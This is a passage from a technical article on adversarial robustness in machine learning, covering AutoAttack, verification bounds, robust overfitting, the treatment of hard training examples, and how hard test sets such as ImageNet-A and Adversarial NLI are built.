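A weak attack can also mislead developers when they use it for both training and testing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples. The attack made images easier for this network to classify. It classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

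Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel, and the resulting change is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s described earlier, the label can be inferred from the perturbation alone.

The effect disappeared with a one-step attack that ignores the correct label and moves the image towards the class that the network considers least likely. A network trained on images altered this way was 77.3% accurate on unaltered images and 73.4% accurate on altered ones at the same budget.

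Even without label leaking, one-step training gave almost no protection against a longer search. A network trained on the one-step version of the attack towards the least likely class was 3.0% accurate when that attack took many small steps, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples, described earlier, failed in the same way.

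### AutoAttack

Developers who test their own defences have to choose the attack's step size, number of steps and loss, and a poor choice makes the defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. Their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributes many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

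Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

Gradient search using cross-entropy fails when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying the toy classifier's weights by 1,000 changes none of its answers but raises B's margin to 1,500. The probability of the wrong label is then below 10^−651, which a computer stores as zero. The input gradient is a multiple of this probability, so it becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD was ineffective against the original network but worked much better after they divided the network's output scores by a constant.

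They therefore introduced another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the scores a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities.

DLR loss = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. The loss is positive only when the network's answer is wrong.

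AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from published papers, excluding defences that use randomness. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original test had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

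The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 results, with a budget of 8/255 or very close to it. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
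| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

With PGD training, the three gradient attacks gave nearly the same result, and the reported figure was only 3 points too high. With neural level sets, the defence with the overconfident scores, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss found almost no adversarial examples. With k-winners-take-all, FAB found none, and random search did better than every gradient attack.

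Random search also did best on eight of the nine MNIST networks in the study. On one of these, which was trained with PGD, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while neither version of Auto-PGD got it below 90.6%. This doesn't contradict the conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient attack, since Square Attack uses no gradients. But it means that resisting gradient attacks is not enough for security, even for networks trained the way Mądry and colleagues recommend.

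AutoAttack became the usual test largely because it needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Using the same test also makes results from different papers easier to compare.

Developers can come to design defences that defeat the particular attacks in a fixed test. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench ranks networks with AutoAttack but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a specific defence, and these have lowered some scores. The robust accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network fell from 18.5% to 7.4% with more restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD. MeanSparse, a method that modifies networks after training, scored 75.28%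 under AutoAttack, which would have been the highest result on the list, but 73.10% under an attack that replaced part of the network with a smooth approximation.

For most leading networks, though, better attacks have only slightly changed the measured robust accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* tested some of these networks with a 30-step attack that directly maximises the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score. The attack gave almost the same robust accuracies as AutoAttack, which takes many more steps. This agreement is reassuring, but both attacks rely heavily on gradients and could miss the same perturbations.

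### Bounds from above

The loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the maximum loss. Verification methods can prove an upper bound, so using both gives a range that contains the true maximum.

The one-dimensional loss from earlier is also a small network with two ReLU units:

loss = 0.8 + 4 × max(0, −0.2 − δ) + max(0, δ + 0.2)

Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest verification methods, computes the range of each unit separately. For δ between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.8, and the second's between 0 and 1.2. The loss therefore can't exceed 0.8 + 4 × 0.8 + 1.2 = 5.2. The true maximum is 4. The bound is too high because the first unit peaks at δ = −1 and the second at δ = 1, so no single perturbation maximizes both.

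PGD started at 0 shows that the maximum loss is at least 2, and interval arithmetic shows that it is at most 5.2. If the model makes a mistake wherever the loss exceeds 3, PGD from 0 misses a mistake. If the threshold were 4.5, the model would make no mistakes, but interval arithmetic couldn't prove it.

A model's robust accuracy is at most its accuracy under attack and at least its certified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a method proves the model classifies correctly and robustly.

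Exact verification finds the true maximum by accounting for every combination of active and inactive units. Once the state of each ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard solver can find the maximum for that combination. The toy loss has two units, so it has at most four combinations, but a network with n units has up to 2^n, or about 10^90 for 300 units.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, in this case with a single forward pass.

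The rest of the proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. One ReLU unit then evaluates each clause:

clause output = 1 − max(0, 1 − (sum of its three terms))

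For each 3-SAT clause, part of the network outputs 1 if at least one of the clause's three terms is true and 0 if all three are false. With n clauses, these outputs add up to n only if every clause is satisfied. Extra units force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. A method that could always decide quickly whether some permitted input makes the network's output reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

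This result describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the fact that most units stay in one state throughout a small ball around the input. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, only about 121 could change state for a typical digit at ε = 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds per digit. For a PGD-trained network with the same design, 546 units could change state and verification took 136 seconds.

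Their method gave the exact robust accuracy of several MNIST networks, which lets us measure how much PGD misses. The networks below share a design, and each was trained to reduce a certified bound on its worst-case loss.

| ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 82.5% |
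| 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 37.5% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost 10 percentage points, and the earlier certified bound understated it by over 13. PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 43% of the correctly classified digits that had one within the ball, compared with 11% at ε = 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the ball, presumably because few permitted perturbations then cause a mistake.

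PGD did about as well on a network trained with PGD. At ε = 0.1, this network was 91.0% accurate under PGD and had an exact robust accuracy of 90.3%, so PGD missed about 12% of the correctly classified digits that had an adversarial example. The network had only 400 units, so the result may not carry over to the much larger networks that lead current rankings.

### The best current results

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues' original work has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same list. Known attacks still make the top network misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

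On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best networks had just under 60% accuracy against AutoAttack in 2024. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives a range of 26% to 64% for robust ImageNet networks. Its range for CIFAR-10 also stops at 64%, well below the top RobustBench result, so its upper figure for ImageNet is not reliable evidence of the best result. Training such networks doesn't seem to require a thorough search. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four robust ImageNet networks trained with only three PGD steps per update, including the highly ranked ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

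Certified accuracies are harder to compare, because RobustBench focuses on accuracy under attack. Its CIFAR-10 list includes one 2020 network designed for verification. That network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, less than half that of the top network.

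## What happens when hard training examples are also perturbed?

Adversarial training usually gives every example, easy or hard, the same perturbation budget. For the four toy points, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.3 lowers every margin by 1.8 but raises the loss on D far more than on A. The last two columns give q, the probability of the wrong label.

| Point | Original loss | Perturbed loss | Increase | Original q | Perturbed q |
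|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.049 | 0.263 | 0.21 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| B | 0.201 | 0.854 | 0.65 | 0.182 | 0.574 |
| C | 0.127 | 0.598 | 0.47 | 0.119 | 0.450 |
| D | 0.974 | 2.396 | 1.42 | 0.622 | 0.909 |

The loss on D, the hardest point, rises fastest in absolute terms, but the losses on the easy points rise more in relative terms, so D's share of the total loss falls from 72% to 58%.

The effect on training depends on the gradient, whose length for a logistic classifier is q times the length of the input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compare a hard example with an easy one when a linear classifier gets both right. They prove that an attack widens the difference between the two gradients if the inputs have about the same length and the attack lowers each margin by less than the average of the two margins. B and A meet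 the condition on margins, and the difference in q between them grows from 0.135 to 0.343. D does not meet it, because the classifier already gets D wrong. D's q can't rise above 1, and the difference in q between D and B shrinks from 0.440 to 0.334. In this simple model, perturbation adds most to the influence of examples that the classifier gets right by a small margin.

### Robust overfitting

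Adversarially trained networks often get worse at resisting attacks on test images late in training, even as they get better at resisting attacks on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this problem, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. The problem is much milder in ordinary training. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Lee and colleagues, a PGD-trained network had a robust accuracy of 51.80% at its best point, while a network of the same design had 46.07% at the end of training. They measured this with A³, a strong attack that adapts its starting points. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best under attack on separate validation images.

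Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced the problem to hard training examples. In each epoch (a full pass through the training data), they attacked every training image with PGD and recorded the loss. They averaged each image's losses over all epochs and ranked the images:

difficulty = share of images with a lower average loss + ½ × share with the same average loss

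The result runs from near 0 for the easiest image to near 1 for the hardest. If the perturbed losses in the table above were the averages, A would have a difficulty of 0.125, C 0.375, B 0.625 and D 0.875, since each point ties with itself. In CIFAR-10, the easiest images of a class look much alike, while the hardest are more varied and some are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Liu and colleagues report that this ranking depends on the type of attack but hardly on the choice of network or the length of training.

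They then divided the training set into ten groups by difficulty and followed each group through PGD training. The network fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups while the error on attacked test images rose. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern after they cut the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Robust accuracy on the hardest training images began to rise just as robust accuracy on the test set began to drop, while accuracy on the easy training images stayed flat.

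### Training on easy or hard images alone

Other things also change late in training, so the timing doesn't prove that fitting the hard images causes the decline. Liu and colleagues therefore trained separate networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 from each class. With PGD training at ε = 8/255, the random images led to robust overfitting, but the easiest did not. Training on the hardest images gave test results close to chance, even with up to three times as many epochs or a different optimiser. With ordinary training, the hardest images gave results well above chance, and results for the three sets differed much less.

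Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment at several budgets, ranking images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Both accuracies in the table are for the full test set, where guessing would give 10%.

| Training budget | Easy images: clean | Easy images: robust | Hard images: clean | Hard images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.46% | – | 77.60% | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 62.00% | 45.47% | 22.54% |
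| 4/255 | 69.65% | 51.51% | 32.17% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 39.56% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Without perturbations, 10,000 hard images were almost as useful as 10,000 easy ones. With perturbations of size 8/255, the network trained on hard images had a robust accuracy of 8.68%, slightly worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues didn't balance the classes, and their hard images came mostly from animal classes such as cats and deer. But Liu and colleagues balanced theirs and also got results close to guessing at 8/255, so the imbalance can't be the main cause of the low accuracy.

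### Removing the hardest images

A network trained on hard images alone is an extreme case. In normal training, the network also sees plenty of easier images, which might help it make use of the hard ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
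| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training images raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, despite the smaller training set, but lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. The easiest images contributed about two points to robust accuracy and nothing measurable to clean accuracy.

The benefit of removal depends on how the images are selected. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's answers on the original and perturbed versions of an image. Removing the hardest tenth of the training set raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%. Removing the same number of images from every class raised it only to 54.22%, and selecting images by three other measures of difficulty didn't improve it. Much of the gain may therefore come from training less on the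 hardest classes rather than from discarding the hardest images within each class.

This may explain why Liu and colleagues, who balanced the classes, were less in favour of removing hard images. They trained networks on the easiest 10,000 images, then the easiest 20,000, and so on up to all 50,000. Adding the harder images kept improving the networks as long as training stopped early.

### A model of memorisation

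Lee and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network can fit hard examples only by memorising them. They build a two-class model with three types of feature. The table gives each feature's average value for an example with label +1 (the signs reverse for −1). All features have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, except where the table gives a value of zero.

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in training | Unseen hard example |
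|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | η | 0 | 0 |
| Weak (there are many of these) | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorisation | 0 | η | βη |

The fraction β is between 0 and 1, and the attack budget ε is larger than βη but smaller than η. Suppose η = 1, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. An attacker can lower the robust feature's average from 1 to 0.5, which still points to the correct label. The same attack lowers a weak feature's average from 0.2 to −0.3, which points to the wrong label. Adversarial training therefore gives the weak features a weight of zero.

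During training, the memorisation feature of a hard example looks as reliable as the robust feature of a normal one. With m normal and n hard examples, the classifier weights the robust and memorisation features in the ratio m to n. For 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the weights are 0.97 and 0.24 when the weight vector is scaled to length 1. On an unseen hard example, the memorisation feature has an average of only 0.2. This helps a little on the unaltered input, but under attack the average falls to −0.3, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong class. More hard training examples therefore raise clean accuracy on hard inputs and lower robust accuracy, as in the removal experiment.

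Accuracy on normal examples also falls in the model, but for a less convincing reason. Normal examples have no memorisation feature, so a smaller robust weight just shrinks their scores. This causes more mistakes only because the proof assumes a fixed, non-zero bias, which has more influence when the scores are smaller.

The central assumption is that hard examples contain no robust feature. To test it, Lee and colleagues trained one network with the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and one without them. The first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on these images, and the second reached 0%. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of them correctly under attack. The 0% partly reflects how Lee and colleagues chose the hard images, which were those often misclassified. The 100% is better evidence of memorisation, because the network fit images that it could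 not have learned to classify robustly from the rest of the data. But real images don't divide neatly into two types. Removing up to about 20% of the images improved robust accuracy at 8/255, but removing more reduced the gain.

### Softer labels for harder images

Because the best share to remove is hard to find, Lee and colleagues propose keeping every image and softening the labels of the hard ones. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this and spreads the rest over the other classes. In their method, the probability depends on the image's difficulty s, which they rescale to run from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest:

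label probability of the correct class = 1 − (1 − λ) × s

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps its ordinary label. The label of an image with s = 0.5 assigns 0.75 to the correct class, and the label of the hardest image assigns 0.5 to the correct class and about 0.056 to each of the other nine. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label, so training does not push the network toward certainty about the hardest images. These images also have less influence on training. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, the gradient with respect to that class's score is −0.9 under the ordinary label and −0.4 under the hardest image's softened label.

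Lee and colleagues first train normally for 90 epochs and count each network's mistakes on the unaltered images. They then switch to the softened labels shortly before memorisation would begin. On CIFAR-10, the switch raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13%. Smoothing every label by about the same average amount gave 51.99%, so the benefit came from directing the smoothing at hard images. Reducing the weight of hard images in the loss gave 53.20%, but lowered clean accuracy to 86.10%.

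The measured gain on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, depends heavily on the attack. Accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the PGD result resembles gradient masking.

### More weight for examples near the boundary

Other researchers drew the opposite conclusion and gave hard examples more weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all the perturbed data. After 100 epochs, the networks it tested still made errors on perturbed training images, and allowing slightly larger perturbations raised the error considerably. It therefore recommends using the limited capacity on images near the decision boundary, which most affect where the boundary lies.

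The paper's method, GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting κ, the number of PGD steps out of K for which the network still classifies the image correctly. One version of the weight is:

weight = ½ × [1 + tanh(λ + 5 × (1 − 2κ/K))]

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the constant λ shifts the curve. Suppose λ = 0, K = 10 and each step changes every feature of the toy points by 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. D is misclassified from the start, so κ = 0 and its weight is almost exactly 1. B becomes misclassified after three steps and has a weight of 0.98. A and C are still classified correctly after all ten steps, so their weights are only about 0.00005. GAIRAT therefore gives B and D almost the same weight, although D has a much higher loss. It would also give the mislabelled point E the maximum weight, and the paper says that it does not deal with outliers.

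In the original tests on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT seemed to improve robust accuracy by about seven percentage points. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) then modified the attack by multiplying the network's output scores by 10 before computing the loss, which changes the gradient but not the predicted classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps | Same attack with scores multiplied by 10 |
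|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The change weakened the attack on the standard network but made it much stronger against GAIRAT, whose robust accuracy fell below that of standard training. This is probably because GAIRAT's scores for different classes were close together. When scores are close, the cross-entropy gradient mixes the effects of all the wrong classes, whereas with larger scores the most promising wrong class dominates the gradient. Hitaj and colleagues note that running PGD for 200 steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer search alone would not have exposed the problem.

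*Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, by Lin, Ji and colleagues (2023), favours hard examples for another reason, which is that adversarially trained networks are usually much more robust on some classes than on others. Their method, HAM, attacks each training image with three PGD steps and drops the image for that epoch if the network still classifies it correctly. The remaining images get the full ten steps. HAM then gives more weight to those for which a single step changed the network's outputs a lot.

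On CIFAR-10, HAM raised robust accuracy from 14.5% to 35.8% on the worst class and from 43.4% to 52.0% on average. Clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.9%. HAM also cut training time per epoch by 45%, because it attacks the easy images for only three steps. Dropping up to 40% of images at random hardly improved the worst class, so the choice of images matters.

These robust accuracies come from 20-step PGD, the same kind of test that overstated GAIRAT's robustness. Since HAM also reweights examples by how they respond to PGD, its gains need confirmation from AutoAttack or a similar test. There is better evidence that softened labels help the weaker classes. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, softened labels raised average robust accuracy under the A³ attack from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five harder CIFAR-10 classes, and from 67.62% to 68.66% on the five easier ones.

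### Weaker perturbations for hard examples

A developer can also keep each example's label and weight but perturb the hard ones less. Friendly adversarial training, which *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* describes, looks for the lowest-loss perturbation that causes a misclassification. In practice, it stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the example, or a few steps later.

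With ε = 0.3 and very small steps, friendly training would leave D unchanged because the classifier already gets it wrong. It would move B just across the boundary, where the loss is 0.693 instead of 0.854. A and C would get the full perturbation, because even that doesn't change how the classifier labels them. D's share of the total loss would be 39%, compared with 58% under standard adversarial training.

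Hitaj and colleagues report clean accuracy of 88.18% for friendly training on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.62% for standard adversarial training. Under a 40-step PGD attack with five restarts, their robust accuracies were 45.80% and 46.08%, respectively. Multiplying the networks' output scores did not strengthen the attack on either network. The milder perturbations in friendly training thus raised clean accuracy by about 1.6 points with almost no measured loss of robustness.

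Instance-wise adversarial training gives each image its own perturbation budget and adjusts it during training. Liu and colleagues found that harder images consistently ended up with smaller budgets. They argue that several successful remedies for robust overfitting all work because they avoid making the network fit hard, fully perturbed images to their original labels.

Metric learning needs a similar restraint, since very hard triplets can make the embedding collapse even without perturbations. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, Zhou and Patel define the hardness of a triplet as the anchor's distance to the positive minus its distance to the negative. They perturb all three images with PGD but stop when the hardness reaches a chosen target. The method is ordinary training if the target is the triplet's original hardness, and standard adversarial training if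 the target is 2, the largest value possible in their setting.

They tested several targets on a dataset of bird photographs. Recall is the share of test images whose nearest neighbour shows the same species. The robustness score combines ten measurements under attack, and higher is better. The required gap α between the two distances was 0.2, so semi-hard triplets have a hardness between −0.2 and 0.

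| Target hardness | Recall | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 55.7% | 6.2 |
| −0.2 | 37.8% | 31.2 |
| −0.1 | 36.8% | 33.8 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 29.7 |
| Rising from −0.2 towards 0 as the loss falls | 38.0% | 32.4 |

The target of 0 collapsed the embedding, so that all images mapped to the same point. The network was useless for finding similar images, but its robustness score was still 29.7, partly because an attacker can hardly move images in a collapsed embedding. A robustness score therefore means little without the accuracy on unaltered images. The rising target had the best recall of the networks trained on perturbed examples, but its advantage over a fixed target of −0.2 was small.

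### When hardness is a useful signal

Label quality is an obvious consideration, since some of the hardest images have the wrong label. But even correct labels on hard images may do little for robustness. Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images with random ones and compared the networks at the end of training:

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
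|---|---|---|
| Kept with their original labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Kept with random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Random labels reduced clean accuracy by 4.5 percentage points but robust accuracy by only 0.4. The original labels were hardly better than random ones for robustness, and removing the images was better than keeping them with either set of labels. Correcting the labels would improve clean accuracy, but on this evidence it would not be enough to prevent robust overfitting.

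The role of model capacity is less clear. Researchers who favour reweighting say that networks have too little capacity to fit all the perturbed data, yet robust overfitting occurs when a network has enough capacity to fit the hard images. Both can be true at different stages of training, because networks take many epochs to fit these images. Liu and colleagues studied how fitting them affects the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply a network's output can change over a short distance in the input. They prove a lower limit on the constant for networks that fit the perturbed training data closely. This limit rises with the perturbation budget and the unpredictability of the labels, and falls as the number of parameters grows. A larger network could therefore in theory fit the same hard examples more smoothly, but training is not guaranteed to find such a solution. For networks trained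 on 10,000 images at 8/255, their estimated upper limit on the constant was about 39 times as high for the hardest images as for the easiest.

More data seems to make the treatment of hard examples less important. Lee and colleagues' softened labels raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network by 1.1 percentage points. When training also used a million generated images, the gain was about half as large, from 57.26% to 57.81%. Liu and colleagues trained a robust CIFAR-10 network for five more epochs on additional images, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.01% to 55.49%. Giving hard images less weight raised it to 56.41%, so most of the improvement came from the additional data.

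However, giving hard images less weight can reduce accuracy. When Lee and colleagues applied the same weighting to standard adversarial training, clean accuracy fell to 25.91%. Their softened labels caused no such drop in any setting they tested.

The size of the perturbation budget has the clearest effect. The table shows results from Lee and colleagues, who trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at three budgets. "Removal" means removing the hardest tenth of the images.

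| Budget | Robust accuracy, standard training | With removal | With softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 84.51% |
| 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 74.01% |
| 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 54.03% |

Part of the effect of ε comes from the attack at test time and would occur even if perturbations did not change training. Liu and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on data that remain separable under attack. With an ℓ2 budget, adversarial training eventually finds the same decision boundary as ordinary training, so any harm from hard training data is the same for both. But that harm raises the error rate more when the budget at test time is larger. Suppose test points lie on average 1 standard deviation from the boundary of a classifier trained on hard data, and 1.5 from the boundary of one trained on easy data. Without an attack, their error rates are 15.9% and 6.7%. An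 attack that moves every point 0.5 standard deviations towards the boundary raises them to 30.9% and 15.9%, so the difference grows from about 9 to 15 percentage points.

This linear model can't account for robust overfitting in deep networks, where perturbations do change what the network learns. At a perturbation size of 2/255, removing the hardest tenth of the images slightly reduced robust accuracy, so those images were still useful. At 4/255 and 8/255, the network did better without them. At all three sizes, it did best when training kept the images but did not require it to fit their labels with full confidence.

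## How are datasets of hard real examples built, and what do their scores mean?

Researchers collect hard examples to test models as well as to train them. The best-known collection is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They used adversarial filtration, discarding the candidates that a chosen model got right. For this technique they cite a 1995 thesis by Kah Kay Sung, whose work with Poggio introduced bootstrapping. Bootstrapping adds a model's mistakes to the training set, whereas ImageNet-A is only for testing. In the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021), who helped build ImageNet-A, borrows a term from mining and calls the images "hard-negative examples or natural adversarial examples".

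### Building ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues picked classes that are easy to tell apart, so that any mistake would be a serious one. A classifier that confuses two similar breeds of terrier has done less badly than one that takes a Persian cat for a candle. They then built the dataset in four steps:

1. Download photographs that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had labelled or tagged with one of the classes. Some came through the search engine DuckDuckGo. The original ImageNet test set was too small a source, because filtering would have left some classes with no images.
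2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. Delete the photograph if either network classifies any crop correctly or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, so that a few common mistakes don't dominate.
4. Select by hand the photographs that are clear and show only one of the classes. Graduate students memorised the classes for this work, which took several months.

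The numbers for dragonflies show how much each step removed:

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Left after the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| Left after the limit on repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Selected by hand | 80 |

About 11% of the photographs passed the filter, and about one in 1,000 ended up in the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have selected hundreds more dragonfly photographs with more time. They estimate that their graduate students would correctly classify about 90% of the 7,500 images in the full dataset.

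### Common mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and found several mistakes that networks make repeatedly. Networks often apply a visual pattern too broadly. They may label metal objects as sundials, or thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. They also rely heavily on colour and texture. One network confidently mislabelled an image as "banana" but classified it correctly after the researchers changed the colours.

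Backgrounds cause mistakes too. Networks associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, so they may label a snowy image "shovel" when it contains no shovel. Predictions can also be unstable. Classifiers labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These descriptions come from browsing the images, so they don't measure how common each kind of mistake is.

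A companion dataset, ImageNet-O, tests whether a model is less confident about objects that belong to none of its classes. It contains 2,000 images from a larger version of ImageNet that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed them with ordinary images and ranked them all by the model's confidence. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% if the model is less confident about every ImageNet-O image than about any ordinary one. A random ranking scores about 16.7%, the share of ImageNet-O images in the mixture. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and the best network in the study scored 24.8%.

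### Other ways to collect hard inputs

ObjectNet is another set of test photographs, chosen without using a model. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that ObjectNet's creators used crowdsourcing and controlled each object's background, rotation and viewpoint. For instance, a worker might have to photograph a chair lying on its back. The photographs are hard because these arrangements are rare in ordinary training data, whichever model is tested.

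People wrote the hard inputs for Adversarial NLI. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that in this kind of data collection, the writers learn immediately whether a model answered correctly and have an incentive to make it fail. The writers for Adversarial NLI tried to fool the language models BERT and RoBERTa over three rounds, with a stronger model after the first round.

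NaturalBench tests models that answer questions about images. Such models can sometimes do better than chance without the images. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on questions with ten possible answers. It answered 35.2% correctly with the images and 23.8% without them, while random guessing would get 10%. NaturalBench guards against this by pairing each question with two images that have different answers. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice, so it gets at most one right.

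Humanity's Last Exam uses language models to filter its questions. Experts submitted difficult questions in their own fields, and the organisers accepted questions that several leading models had failed and human reviewers had approved. When the exam came out in early 2025, leading models answered fewer than one in ten correctly. Scores have risen steeply since then.

### The selection effect

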